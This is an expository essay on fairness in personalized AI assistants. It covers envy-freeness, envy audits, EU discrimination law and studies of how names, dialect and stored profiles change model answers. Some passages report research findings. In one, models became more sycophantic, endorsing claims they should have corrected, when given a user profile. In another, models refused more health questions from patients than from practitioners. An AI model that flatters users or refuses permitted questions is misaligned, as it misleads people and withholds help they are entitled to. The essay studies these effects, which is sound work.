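A rule that gives everyone the same distribution always satisfies individual fairness, so individual fairness can require an assistant to ignore what people like. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a university that assigns job interviews. Three equally qualified students each prefer a different employer. Individual fairness forbids giving each student the interview she wants, because all three must have the same chances, while the envy test allows it. But if a fourth student with much lower grades wants the same employer as the first, the envy test requires the university to give both of them the interview or neither, even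 if slots are limited.

Their proposal, preference-informed individual fairness, combines the two ideas. For every pair i and j, there must be some distribution p such that

D(p, M(j)) ≤ d(i, j), and i likes M(i) at least as much as p.

The condition allows Ruth to get something very different from what Omar gets if she likes it at least as much as some treatment that would have been similar enough to his. If d is 0 for every pair, p has to be Omar's own distribution, and the condition becomes ordinary envy-freeness.

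An example shows how the three tests differ. Ruth likes only short replies, Omar likes only long ones, and d between them is 0.2.

| Chance of a short reply (Ruth, Omar) | Individual fairness | Envy-freeness | Preference-informed fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0% | fails | passes | passes |
| 75%, 90% | passes | fails | passes |
| 50%, 90% | fails | fails | fails |

The first row shows good personalization. In the second row, each person would prefer the other's mix, but the mixes differ by no more than the distance between the two people allows. In the third row, Ruth would need short replies at least 70% of the time.

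Preference-informed fairness can give users much more value than individual fairness. If users divide evenly among ten favourite styles and get nothing from the other nine, treating them all identically achieves only a tenth of the possible value. But anything that passes the envy test also passes the preference-informed one, so Ruth's useless cover letter still passes. Kim and colleagues suggest adding a minimum level of benefit where this is a concern. They also assume that the decision-maker knows what people prefer, and warn that its estimates may be less accurate for a minority.

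### When are two conversations similar?

Someone has to choose the distance in both tests that use one. Dwork and colleagues want it to be public and open to revision, perhaps set by a regulator, and they expect it to be only society's best current approximation. For a loan, one can at least start from the likelihood of repayment, but a general assistant does too many different tasks for one such scale. Ruth and Omar may be alike for a question about ants but very different for one about medicines.

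One approach is to compare the texts. *Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025) used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, to find similar medical exam questions, and then prompted a model to treat them consistently. But similarly worded questions can need different answers. "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" and "Can I take paracetamol with warfarin?" differ by one word but involve different risks.

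People could judge similarity instead. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) proposed building the distance from the answers of a fair-minded human arbiter, who compares people with a few representative individuals. *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (2022) asked crowd workers which pairs of sentences deserved the same treatment. The workers sometimes disagreed, and the researchers evaluated their method against the majority's view. A majority vote doesn't show that the minority was mistaken. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) argues that similarity between people is a contested idea, which papers on individual fairness often play down.

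A provider can also choose a distance that excuses unequal treatment. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2022) argues that the requirement is very weak for some features and distances. If the distance counts Ruth's recorded diagnosis as a large difference from Omar, the assistant can be guarded with her on every topic and still meet the requirement. If the distance ignores the diagnosis, the assistant may have to give them similar answers about medicines even when they need different ones.

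Two conversations might count as similar if the same reply would serve both users equally well. The distance between the conversations then depends on the users' preferences, and Kim and colleagues prove that for some preferences no distance makes individual fairness agree with the envy test. Suppose Ruth and Omar both like a worked example best, but her second choice is a diagram and his is a list of steps. They should have similar chances of getting the example but may have very different chances of getting the diagram, and a single number for how similar they are can't represent both.

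## Comparing how requests are answered

Omar's cover letter was no use to Ruth. She may still have a complaint, though, if an assistant that treated her requests the way it treats his would have written her a better one. To catch that complaint, we can take Ruth's bundle to be her response policy and try Omar's policy on the requests that she makes. Do and colleagues set up the comparison this way for recommender systems. In the notation used here, the value of any policy π to user i is

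U_i(π) = Σ_x q_i(x) Σ_y π(y | x) u_i(x, y).

The inner sum averages over the replies the policy might give to one request, and the outer sum averages over user i's own mix of requests. The arrangement is ε-envy-free if, for every pair of users i and j,

U_i(π_j) ≤ U_i(π_i) + ε.

Values run from 0 to 1, so with ε = 0.05, a gain of up to 5% of the scale doesn't count as envy.

The auditor can put Ruth's question about the damp clause in her lease to either policy, so there is no need to find two users who asked the same thing. Because the formula averages over draws, one unlucky draw doesn't determine the result.

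The averaging can also hide much worse answers on a topic the user rarely asks about. Suppose nine in ten of Ruth's requests are about chemistry and the rest are about tax. Her own policy is worth 0.7 to her on chemistry and 0.4 on tax, while Omar's would be worth 0.6 and 0.9. Her average is 0.67 with her own policy and 0.63 with his, so she doesn't envy him, although his tax answers are far better. With ε at 0, she would envy him only if more than a sixth of her requests were about tax. And if she gave up asking about tax because the answers were poor, the poor answers themselves would have reduced tax's weight in the average to almost nothing.

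### Why ideal personalization creates no envy

The proof is the earlier argument about choosing from a common menu, except that the provider does the choosing. If π_i* and π_j* are the available policies that users i and j value most, then

U_i(π_i*) ≥ U_i(π_j*).

This requires the provider to know what each user values and to choose from the same set of policies for everyone.

Do and colleagues show how a well-meant rule can break the second condition. Suppose a music service must give each genre a share of Ruth's recommendations in proportion to how much she likes the records in it. She values two jazz records at 1 and 0, and two folk records at 0.8 and 0.7. Jazz gets 1/2.5, or 40%, and folk gets 60%. The service plays her favourite in each genre, which is worth

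0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88.

Omar values the same jazz records at 0.8 and 0.7 and the folk records at 1 and 0, so his shares are 60% jazz and 40% folk. Each user's recommendations would be worth 0.92 to the other, so Omar and Ruth envy each other. A rule that fixed the same shares for everyone would create no envy, because the service could then also have given Ruth the policy that is best for Omar. By the same reasoning, an assistant can cap all replies at 500 words without creating envy, but a cap that depends on how patient each user seems may create it.

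Do and colleagues also measured how much envy can result from trying to make users equally satisfied. They used an algorithm to estimate, from the listening histories of about 1,900 users of the music service Last.fm, how much each person would like records they hadn't played. They then compared the best recommendations for each user with recommendations chosen under a heavy penalty for unequal satisfaction. The penalty lowered total utility from 1726 to 1552 and left 61% of users envying someone by more than 0.05. With film ratings from MovieLens, total utility fell from 1761 to 1671, and 13% of users were envious.

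A system that partly knows people's preferences can cause more envy than one that knows less or more about them. When the simulated recommender could represent only one dimension of taste, it gave everyone the same popular items, so nobody envied anyone else. Envy appeared when the model had a few more dimensions, then declined as the model became detailed enough to capture people's tastes.

### The audit, step by step

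The audit that Do and colleagues propose, in which Ruth sometimes sees another user's recommendations, runs as follows.

1. The auditor picks Ruth as the target user and draws a number of other users, whose policies become the candidates.
2. Each time Ruth uses the service, she gets either her normal recommendation or the one that a candidate's policy would have made in the same context. The auditor records how she responds.
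3. The auditor keeps a confidence interval for the value to Ruth of every policy, including her own. These intervals are wide enough to hold at every moment of the audit together, so the auditor can check them after each response without raising the risk of a false result.
4. Before trying a candidate, the auditor calculates whether this could push Ruth's average over the whole audit below a set fraction of what her own policy would have given her. If it could, she gets her normal recommendation.
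5. The auditor drops a candidate when the top of its interval is no higher than the bottom of Ruth's own interval plus ε. The audit ends with a finding of envy if the bottom of some candidate's interval rises above the top of Ruth's own. It ends with a finding of no envy larger than ε when no candidates remain.

Suppose the interval for Ruth's own policy is 0.60 to 0.64 and ε is 0.05. The auditor drops any candidate whose interval has an upper end of 0.65 or less. A candidate with an interval of 0.66 to 0.72 proves envy, and one with an interval of 0.61 to 0.70 needs more trials. If a candidate is truly better than Ruth's policy by less than ε, a finding of envy and a finding of no envy both count as correct. Without this allowance, an audit of a borderline case might never end.

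Protecting Ruth from bad recommendations can shorten the audit, because her normal recommendations narrow the interval for her own policy, which every comparison uses. If she is envious, the trials may leave her better off on average than she would have been without an audit.

Comparing every user with every other user would be slow, since 2,000 users make 3,998,000 ordered pairs. Do and colleagues therefore offer a weaker guarantee. A user counts as envious if more than a fraction γ of the other users' policies would serve her better by more than ε, and the system passes if at most a fraction λ of users are envious. In their experiments, ε is 0.05, λ and γ are both 0.1, and the permitted chance of error, δ, is 0.05.

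One part covers an unlucky sample of users. If more than a tenth of all users were envious, the chance that M randomly chosen users included none of them would be at most (1 − λ)^M, which is less than e^(−λM). To keep this below δ/3, the auditor needs

M ≥ ln(3/δ)/λ = ln(60)/0.1 ≈ 40.9, so 41 users.

Another part covers an unlucky sample of policies. If more than a tenth of the policies would serve Ruth better, the chance that K random ones all miss is at most (1 − γ)^K. With 41 users, each can have only δ/(3 × 41) of the permitted error, so

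K ≥ ln(3 × 41/δ)/ln(1/(1 − γ)) = ln(2460)/ln(1/0.9) ≈ 74.1, so 75 policies.

The remaining third covers the chance that some confidence interval is wrong. There are 41 × 75 = 3,075 pairs, regardless of how many people use the service.

The certificate does not rule out better treatment for a small group. If 5% of accounts got a version that everyone would prefer, each person outside that group would envy only about 5% of the others, so nobody would count as envious under this definition. In practice, 3,075 random pairs would almost certainly include some of those accounts and reveal the envy. But if only one account in ten thousand had the better version, the sample would include none of them about three times in four.

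Do and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated listeners and film viewers, with policies that depended only on the user, not on context. One recommender produced envy among its users, while the other passed, partly because it personalized less. It chose more randomly, so its users got more similar recommendations.

### Running the audit on an assistant

An auditor of an assistant would need to run Omar's policy on Ruth's requests, which requires access that outsiders don't have. The provider could do this with copies of both user states. The copies must be frozen because Do and colleagues assume that policies and needs stay fixed during the audit, whereas an assistant's memory may change with every conversation. The trial replies must also stay out of Ruth's memory, or the audit would alter the policy it is measuring. Akbulut and colleagues found that repeated exposure can change how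 people use a chatbot, so the auditor should mix the two kinds of reply in random order rather than use Ruth's policy for a week and then Omar's for a week.

Most of the effort in an audit goes into collecting ratings. To estimate the gap between two averages of yes-or-no ratings to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, an auditor may need about 770 ratings of each policy. At ten ratings a day, Ruth would need five months for a single comparison. In the worst case, where every candidate is better than her own policy by half of ε, the bound that Do and colleagues prove is more than 100 million ratings per person. Real audits should need far fewer, but a user still won't rate replies from 75 strangers' policies in any realistic amount of time.

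Text has an advantage over music here because the assistant can write both Ruth's and Omar's versions of a reply to the same request, and Ruth can read them side by side. Using the same request removes the variation between easy and hard requests. A hundred such comparisons would show, to within about ten percentage points, how often she prefers Omar's version, but not by how much. If she slightly prefers his version most of the time but it is occasionally disastrous, she may not envy him on average. The method also works much better for single requests than for long conversations.

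Another way to save Ruth's time is to train a model to predict her choices. *UXBench Pro* tested this on 800 pairs of replies from a Chinese assistant's logs, where the user's own choice was known. A model trained on users' choices picked the right reply in 76.9% of pairs, and in 81.9% when it also saw a short profile of the user. Human annotators were right in 82.7%. General-purpose models that were simply asked to judge did much worse, scoring 55% to 65% without the profile. Even the best model's errors would make differences look smaller in an audit. If Ruth prefers Omar's replies 60% of the time and the judge is wrong at random on 18% of pairs, the measured rate will be about 56%. In practice, the judge would probably be wrong more often about people with unusual tastes, who are also the people most likely to get a badly tailored assistant.

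The comparison also raises a privacy problem. Do and colleagues say that the auditor must check whether using other people's policies reveals anything about them, then assume the problem is solved. That may be tolerable for a music service, where Ruth would only hear a few songs that suit somebody else. But an assistant running on Omar's user state might answer Ruth's question about painkillers by advising caution because of his kidney disease. Removing his name wouldn't help much if she knows that the comparison is with one of her colleagues. The provider could show the replies only to a judge model, but then the audit would no longer rest on Ruth's own judgement. Leaving Omar's stored facts out of the swap is safer, and there is a better reason than privacy for doing so.

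### What moves in the swap

Omar's full policy is p(y | x, f_Omar, h_Omar, θ_Omar), where f stands for stored facts, h for handling instructions and θ for the underlying model. If Ruth's request is answered using this whole policy, her cover letter to the bakery will describe Omar's nine years in accountancy. Suppose that letter is worth 0.1 to her, while the letter from her own assistant, which handles her requests carelessly, is worth 0.4. She doesn't envy Omar, although an assistant that took as much care as Omar's does and also knew her history might have written a letter worth 0.8.

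Swapping whole policies can therefore remove envy for a bad reason. As an assistant stores more facts about each user and relies on them more, other people's policies become less useful to Ruth, so the provider can pass the test more easily, however carelessly it treats her.

Experiments that give a model another person's data suggest that the size of this effect depends on who that person is. In *PRIME*, Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang (2025) built personalized models for people who post on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The model had to pick the reply that had persuaded the author, and it did worse when given other users' histories. *Less Is Personal* (2026) replaced each user's profile with that of another user with matched content, and an index of output quality fell only from 100.0 to 99.1. A finer measure, how much the profile helped the model predict the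 user's real text, fell by about two-fifths. An auditor could therefore limit the comparison to people whose facts resemble Ruth's. But 12.5% of the records in that study had no suitable match, and those would include the most unusual users.

Moving Omar's facts can also make Ruth envy him when he is treated no better. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages that each tempt an assistant to agree with a particular invented person. They measured how often 14 models endorsed a claim that they should have corrected or qualified. When the model also received a one-paragraph profile of that person just before the message, the rate rose by 6.97 percentage points on average. Another person's profile made little difference. Suppose the same happens with real users, so the assistant flatters both Ruth and Omar because it has their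 profiles. If Ruth's requests go to Omar's whole policy, his profile doesn't match what she writes, so the flattery largely disappears and she may well prefer the franker reply. Yet Omar never gets that frankness himself, so her envy shows only that she would prefer an assistant that doesn't know her.

The alternative is to keep Ruth's facts and move the rest:

p(y | x, f_Ruth, h_Omar, θ_Omar).

The letter now mentions Ruth's own work, and the assistant treats her in the same manner and with the same care as Omar. If both have the same underlying model, only the handling instructions have changed. This seems the better default, because Ruth's complaint is about how the assistant treats her.

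One weakness of asking whether Ruth would trade her instructions for Omar's is that some instructions only make sense with the facts behind them. If Omar's include "answer in Portuguese", Ruth will reject the whole set, even if it also includes "point out weak arguments", which she would love to have. The auditor can avoid this by offering her one instruction at a time. This makes the test stricter, since Ruth can then complain about each feature she would like, even when she wouldn't trade her whole set for his. That seems reasonable for most instructions, because the provider can give Ruth the same frankness as Omar without taking it from him. It is less reasonable for an instruction that uses scarce computing power, such as "think for ten minutes before answering".

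The other, more serious weakness is that the comparison can miss flattery caused by stored facts about a user. In an experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models became less candid when given profiles that described people but contained no instruction about candour. This happened with all 14 models, though by very different amounts, such as 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The people were invented and the messages were provocative, so the figures don't measure how often real users are flattered, but they do show that a stored fact can work like a handling instruction. If Ruth's facts stay with her, the flattery they produce appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

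### Three entries that are hard to sort

One could reply that the fact should stay with Ruth, while anything the assistant does because of it should count as treatment and move. The table applies this rule to three entries an assistant might store.

| Stored entry | What stays with the user | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| "is a nurse" | her training and the needs of her job | readiness to discuss doses, number of warnings |
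| "is anxious" | a condition that bears on the question | softened corrections, reassurance, advice to see a professional |
| "reads at a basic level" | the words and sentences she can follow | how much the reply covers |

The nurse seems the easiest case, since her job is plainly a fact about her. Suppose Ruth is the nurse, and Omar, who looks after his sick father, wants to know the maximum dose of a drug. *Who's Asking?* (2025) tested language models on health questions with and without a clue to the asker's role. The models refused 8% of questions that gave no role, 15% of those from patients, 9% from caregivers and 5% from practitioners. If a model's readiness to answer counts as part of the treatment Omar would get by swapping with Ruth, he may envy her. If it counts as part of being a nurse, it stays with her and he has no complaint. A provider may have good reason to discuss overdoses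 more freely with clinicians, though it can rarely check that someone is one. Even so, it seems better to count the readiness as part of the treatment, record the envy, and make the provider justify the difference than to hide the difference by defining it as part of being a nurse.

The software may have only guessed that Ruth "is anxious" from a few messages she sent at two in the morning. If the auditor leaves that entry in her user state, the model may keep reassuring her even under Omar's instructions, so the swap will miss the harm. If the auditor removes it, the model may recommend strong coffee to someone with panic attacks. The auditor could keep the entry only for questions where it changes what is true or safe, which means judging each request separately. The stakes can be high, as in *MedRedFlag* (2026), where physicians reviewed models' answers to patients with mistaken assumptions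 and found that the models did worse when patients expressed health anxiety. If Ruth really is anxious and gentler replies help her, she won't prefer Omar's, and no problem arises.

"Reads at a basic level" serves almost entirely as an instruction to write simply, though it is worded as a fact. If the swap includes this instruction, Ruth gets Omar's dense paragraphs, dislikes them and doesn't envy him. But her actual complaint may be that her simple replies leave things out. In *Who's Asking?*, answers to patients were easier to read but had 15% less knowledge content on average than answers to the same questions without a role. In *UXBench Pro*, the more an assistant shortened its replies when it saw a user's profile, the worse its personalized replies tended to fare against its ordinary ones (a correlation of 0.96, though across only seven assistants). A more useful swap would give Ruth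 everything Omar's reply covers, at her reading level. Someone would have to rewrite Omar's reply to produce this version, because no setting in the user state separates reading level from coverage.

When an auditor can't decide how to classify an entry, she can run the swap under each classification. If Ruth envies Omar in both cases, the classification doesn't affect her complaint. If the results differ, the auditor should report which entry made the difference.

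### The comparator in EU discrimination law

Courts have to decide what to hold fixed when someone complains of unequal treatment by an employer or a shop. Under Article 2 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), direct discrimination occurs when one person is treated less favourably on grounds of racial or ethnic origin than another "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". O'Cinneide writes in *Key Concepts in EU Discrimination Legislation* that the other EU directives on discrimination use essentially the same definition.

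Because the definition includes the words "would be", a claimant can compare herself with a hypothetical person, which helps when a request is as unusual as Ruth's question about her lease. ERA's *Applying EU Anti-Discrimination Law* (2025), a set of training slides for judges, divides the definition into less favourable treatment, a comparable situation and a protected ground. *Direct discrimination*, in the Handbook on European non-discrimination law, describes the comparator as a person in a similar situation who lacks the protected characteristic. Suppose the assistant has inferred from Ruth's conversations that she is Roma and gives her a vague answer about whether her landlord must fix the damp. Her comparator is a person who isn't Roma and asks the same question about the same lease and damp.

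Unlike either swap, this comparison changes one characteristic in the stored facts and keeps all the facts that make the situation comparable. It can therefore detect an assistant that reacts badly to something it has stored, which the swap of handling instructions misses. It also avoids most of the privacy problem because it doesn't require Omar's data.

But the legal test is much narrower than the envy test. Being a nurse isn't a racial or ethnic ground, so Omar couldn't use this directive to complain that the assistant answers nurses more freely. The definition also doesn't refer to what the claimant prefers, so Ruth might like a reply that a court would consider less favourable, or envy one that it would consider equivalent. The word "comparable" also leaves much room for dispute. If the assistant has stored both Ruth's origin and a reading level that it guessed from her spelling, the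 provider may argue that she should be compared with another person who reads at that level.

The directive covers that case with a second test, for indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of a particular origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. An assistant that guesses reading level from spelling may often misjudge people who write in a second language. Simpler wording might be an appropriate way to help them, but it would be harder to show that leaving out half the answer was necessary.

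The directive applies to services available to the public, which seem to include a consumer assistant, though member states had to put the rules into national law. Under Article 8, once a claimant in a civil case establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the respondent has to prove that there was none. This rule suits this kind of service because Ruth can't see how the assistant would have answered her comparator, whereas the provider can find out by changing the stored entry and sending the request again.

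## What changes when only the apparent user changes

It is easy to change one stored entry and send the request again, and several research teams have done this on a large scale. The test is similar to the swap of response policies, which answers Ruth's request the way Omar's assistant would. Here, though, the researchers keep Ruth's own assistant and tell it that she has a different name, age or background.

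### Replaying chats under another name

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new replies as if the user had another name. Their paper, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, is about fairness towards the person using the chatbot, as opposed to someone whom a bank or employer judges with its help. They varied names because ChatGPT often has the user's name. At the time, it had access to the name in about 15% of chats, and the name was the most common single entry in its memory. The team also supplied names through custom instructions, and the biases they measured this way were highly correlated with those from their other method.

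One request in the paper reads "suggest 5 simple projects for ece". The abbreviation can mean electrical and computer engineering or early childhood education. When the stored name was Anthony, 95% of the replies were about engineering, compared with about half when it was Ashley.

Since replies vary by chance, one pair in which Ashley gets children's crafts and Anthony gets circuits proves little. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the pairs that go the other way. The score for a request x is

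h(x) = Pr(pair fits a harmful stereotype) − Pr(pair fits its reverse).

Suppose a woman's name gets an education reply with probability p and a man's name with probability q, and every mixed pair counts in one direction or the other. Then

h(x) = p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q.

If p and q are both 0.5, a quarter of the pairs fit the stereotype and a quarter reverse it, so the score is 0. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.05, roughly the figures for Ashley and Anthony, the score is 0.45. The overall rate of harmful stereotypes is the average of h(x) over all requests.

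The researchers gave GPT-4o the request and both replies, without saying which reply went with which name, and asked it to judge whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. When an earlier version of the instructions revealed the groups, GPT-4o rated nearly every difference as harmful, and often did so even after the researchers swapped the group labels. In the final version, it judged each pair of replies twice, once in each order.

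To see where problems arose, the team used a sample of 10,000 requests to define 66 common tasks in nine domains: art, business and marketing, education, employment, entertainment, health, law, technology and travel. They then classified about a million more requests, and roughly a third fitted one of these tasks. The names suggested two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. The replies came from six OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o mini and o1-preview.

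GPT-4o's ratings showed no statistically significant difference in the quality of replies to different groups of names, including on 100,000 random chats answered by GPT-4o mini. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), reports harmful stereotypes in around 0.1% of cases overall and up to about 1% in some domains on older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rate, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. Requests to write a story produced the most stereotypes. Rap songs, business plans and career advice were also among the more affected tasks. Reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards better replies, greatly reduced the bias.

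A low average can hide a large effect on a few requests. If one request in 450 showed as much bias as the one about "ece" and the rest showed none, the overall rate would still be 0.1%.

The team also checked GPT-4o's judgements against those of crowd workers. On 50 pairs of replies to public prompts, the correlation for gender stereotypes was 0.86, and the two agreed on the direction in 90% of cases. For comparisons with White names, the correlation was 0.75 for Asian names, 0.67 for Black names and only 0.34 for Hispanic names. The low rates for gender are therefore more reliable than those for race. Using Llama or Claude models as judges did not substantially improve agreement with people.

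GPT-4o also listed differences that need not be harmful. It rated the reply to a woman's name as having simpler explanations in 53% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference, and it found slightly more technical terms in replies to men's names. This small gap is uncertain because GPT-4o's ratings of features such as simplicity matched people's ratings only weakly.

All six models are now old, and none is among the current ChatGPT models described at the start. OpenAI has since made the method part of its standard evaluations, and its system card for GPT-5.6, the document on that model's safety tests, still has a section on first-person fairness. But newer models would not remove a limitation that Eloundou and colleagues point out. Groups also differ in how they write and what they ask about, and changing a name does not alter either of these.

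### Different signs of the same group

Two papers from January 2026 tested whether it matters how a model learns who is asking. For Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, the test cases were questions about health, salaries and the law whose right answers shouldn't depend on race or gender. One user, for example, has had unexplained weight loss for two days and asks whether to see a doctor. The researchers signalled that the user was Black or White, male or female, in four ways:

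- a memory entry with a first name
- a memory entry that stated the group outright
- an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group
- for race only, a version of the request in African American Vernacular English

They used 14.8 million prompts and three models (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2), and allowed only "yes", "no" or a number as an answer.

The kind of cue the researchers used to signal a user's group affected the answers more than the group itself. For each prompt, they measured how far the cue moved the answer from the model's answer without one. When the same kind of cue signalled Black and White users, the shifts for the two groups had a correlation of about 0.98. When different kinds of cue signalled the same group, the correlation was about 0.66.

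An audit that relies on one cue can get the direction of a disparity wrong. In eight of the nine combinations of three tasks and three models, one cue gave Black users clearly higher results than White users while another gave them clearly lower ones. The results for gender also reversed in eight of the nine. Measured against the direction that most cues agreed on, a single cue gave the wrong direction in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

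A cue can also change the answer without the model identifying the user's group. When the researchers asked OLMo 2 to guess users' race, it never guessed "Black" from the dialect, yet its answers showed the largest dialect gaps of the three models. The wording itself may be part of the explanation, since the dialect version of a request scored at a lower school reading grade than the original, and reading grade helped predict the answers in all nine combinations.

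A name in memory changes the user state s, but dialect changes the request x, so comparing only identical requests would never detect the dialect gap.

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six cues on seven models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B. They asked 1,666 questions on behalf of ten kinds of user, each defined by age, gender or race. The questions came from eight sets, on topics such as salaries, government benefits, false medical claims and who was at fault in quarrels described on Reddit. The table shows how many of the 24 combinations of question set and attribute had a statistically significant difference between groups under three of the cues.

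| How the model learned about the user | Combinations with a difference, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| A name in the system prompt | 1 |
| An earlier conversation written by a real person | 9 |
| An explicit statement in the user's message | 20 |

Another cue produced exactly the same differences in only two of the nine combinations in the middle row. Some effects were large. When age was stated explicitly, the model recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users and advised them to see a doctor over ten percentage points more often.

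The figure of 20 out of 24 probably exaggerates what most users experience, because people seldom mention their race or gender before asking a question. Someone who does write "I'm 62" before asking about a salary may want the answer to take her age into account. Weeber and colleagues make the first point themselves and suggest that models treat an explicit mention as a request to personalize.

Names in the system prompt or in memory made little difference in either study, which fits OpenAI's low rates and extends the finding to a newer model, GPT-5.2. But this also means OpenAI tested one of the weakest signals available. After a year of use, an assistant with memory may have explicitly stored Ruth's job, income, family and health.

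### A whole biography in memory

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, put this kind of profile into the system prompt. They wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of each of thirty personas. The two versions differed in money, family, connections and social position. In one pair, the advantaged user is a full professor at Stanford and the disadvantaged user is an adjunct at a regional university.

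They then gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the model has to choose what he most likely feels, which is joy. The user's biography is irrelevant to how Kevin feels. The researchers dropped nine questions whose answers reviewers thought might depend on a person's background, leaving 33. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

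| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |

Adding a profile changed the score significantly for 11 of the 15 models, nearly always for the worse. Fang and colleagues emphasize that several strong models did better for advantaged users. The first three rows show this, but Qwen2.5 7B did better for less advantaged users. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 90B, the gap between the two kinds of user is much smaller than the loss from adding a profile. With 33 questions, each worth three points, the scores without a profile are rough, but Llama's loss amounts to more than six questions.

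Suppose Ruth has the disadvantaged profile, Omar has the advantaged one, and both want their assistant to read other people's feelings correctly. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ruth would gain less than three points if the model treated her as it treats Omar. Either of them would gain more than ten points if the model had no profile of them. An auditor who compares only Ruth and Omar will miss this larger loss, so the audit also needs a third user whose memory is off.

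In another experiment, the user asked for advice about her feelings, such as anxiety before a presentation, and the researchers scored the advice against an expert ranking. They tested three models with 81 short profiles that combined gender, age, religion and ethnicity. Claude 3.7 scored lower for women and non-binary users than for men, while a version of Qwen3 4B scored higher for them. These scores are a weaker measure of what users would want. If Ruth can't afford to lose her job, advice to confront her manager may be wrong for her even if the experts ranked it highest. The researchers had removed nine situations where reviewers thought the best answer might depend on who was asking, but the reviewers were not the users.

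### Tone and hedging

Two replies can give the same advice but differ in manner, which is harder to measure than right answers or recommended salaries. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) put 30 career questions to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. Each question began with a description of the user, such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". The eight descriptions varied the user's age, gender and whether they were born in the United States. The models had to reply in a fixed format of about 120 to 150 words.

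Neither model refused any requests, so an audit that counted only refusals would have found equal treatment. The researchers also counted hedging expressions, such as "might" and "it depends". GPT-4 averaged 0.73 for younger men born in the United States and 0.40 for older women born there. The difference was half the standard deviation of the gaps between the paired replies (d = 0.50, p = 0.012). Llama's replies scored 0.55 for positive tone when the user was an older immigrant woman and 0.75 when the user was a younger immigrant man (d = 0.39, p = 0.047).

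This evidence is weak because the gaps are small and could be due to chance. The paper defines hedging as a rate per 100 words, but all its averages are multiples of 1/30, which looks more like a count averaged over 30 replies. If it is a count, the largest gaps are about a third of a hedging expression per reply, and if it is a rate, about half of one. Eight descriptions make 28 pairs, so two models and two measures give 112 comparisons. Five or six of those should fall below p = 0.05 by chance alone, and the paper's lists of the largest gaps contain only three that do. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues didn't correct for the number of comparisons, and they call the results exploratory.

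Even if the gap held up on more prompts, we would not know who was treated worse. Omar may find "you might ask for a raise" timid, or he may think it more honest than "ask for a raise" because the assistant doesn't know his boss.

### Keeping the content the same

If a user's identity changes the facts in an answer for no good reason, one remedy is to hide the identity until the facts are settled. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-step method for doing this.

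1. Software finds statements of identity in the request, such as "I am a senior citizen", and a language model decides whether each one affects what the answer should contain.
2. A model removes the irrelevant statements, and the assistant answers the remaining question.
3. If the provider wants a personal style, a model rewrites this answer for the user, changing only its presentation. Another check compares the two versions, and if the meaning has changed, the user gets the plain one.

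The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones using Llama 3.3 70B's internal activity. The classifier was right 86% to 87% of the time whatever identity the prompt stated, although the accuracy of the model's own answers varied by up to 3.8 percentage points. Identity therefore seems to affect which answer the model gives more than the information it has. This gave the researchers a reason to intervene in the request instead of the model.

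To measure the variation, they tested 18 identities, from "PhD" to "unemployed", and averaged how far the score s_i for each identity lay from the mean score s̄:

PB = (1/18) Σ_i |s_i − s̄|.

If half the identities scored 79% and half 81%, PB would be 1 point. The first two steps reduced PB by 77% on average on four benchmarks, which covered true and false beliefs, hard exam questions, ambiguous questions and harmful requests. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B. Llama's scores stayed almost exactly where they were without any stated identity. Instructing the models to ignore the user's identity was less reliable and increased the variation on harmful requests by 32%.

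The underlying change is less dramatic than the 77% suggests, because PB started below one point in ten of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The clearest exception is gpt-oss-20B on the exam questions, where PB fell from 4.5 points to 0.25.

Using the third step, the assistant could handle the stored entry "reads at a basic level" by settling the content first and then simplifying the wording. Zhang and colleagues tried this with users described as high-school students or as having PhDs. The reading level of the answers differed substantially between the two groups, but their accuracy varied less than with ordinary prompting.

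But the test questions mostly had fixed answers, which made it easier to decide what was relevant. The rewritten requests matched human judgement in 98.8% of 500 cases. In one error, the method removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. Relevance will often be harder to judge in real requests. "As a father" adds nothing to a question about the boiling point of water, but it may matter a great deal when someone asks whether to take a job in another city. The method also covers only identities stated in the request, so it would miss one suggested by dialect or stored in a memory profile.

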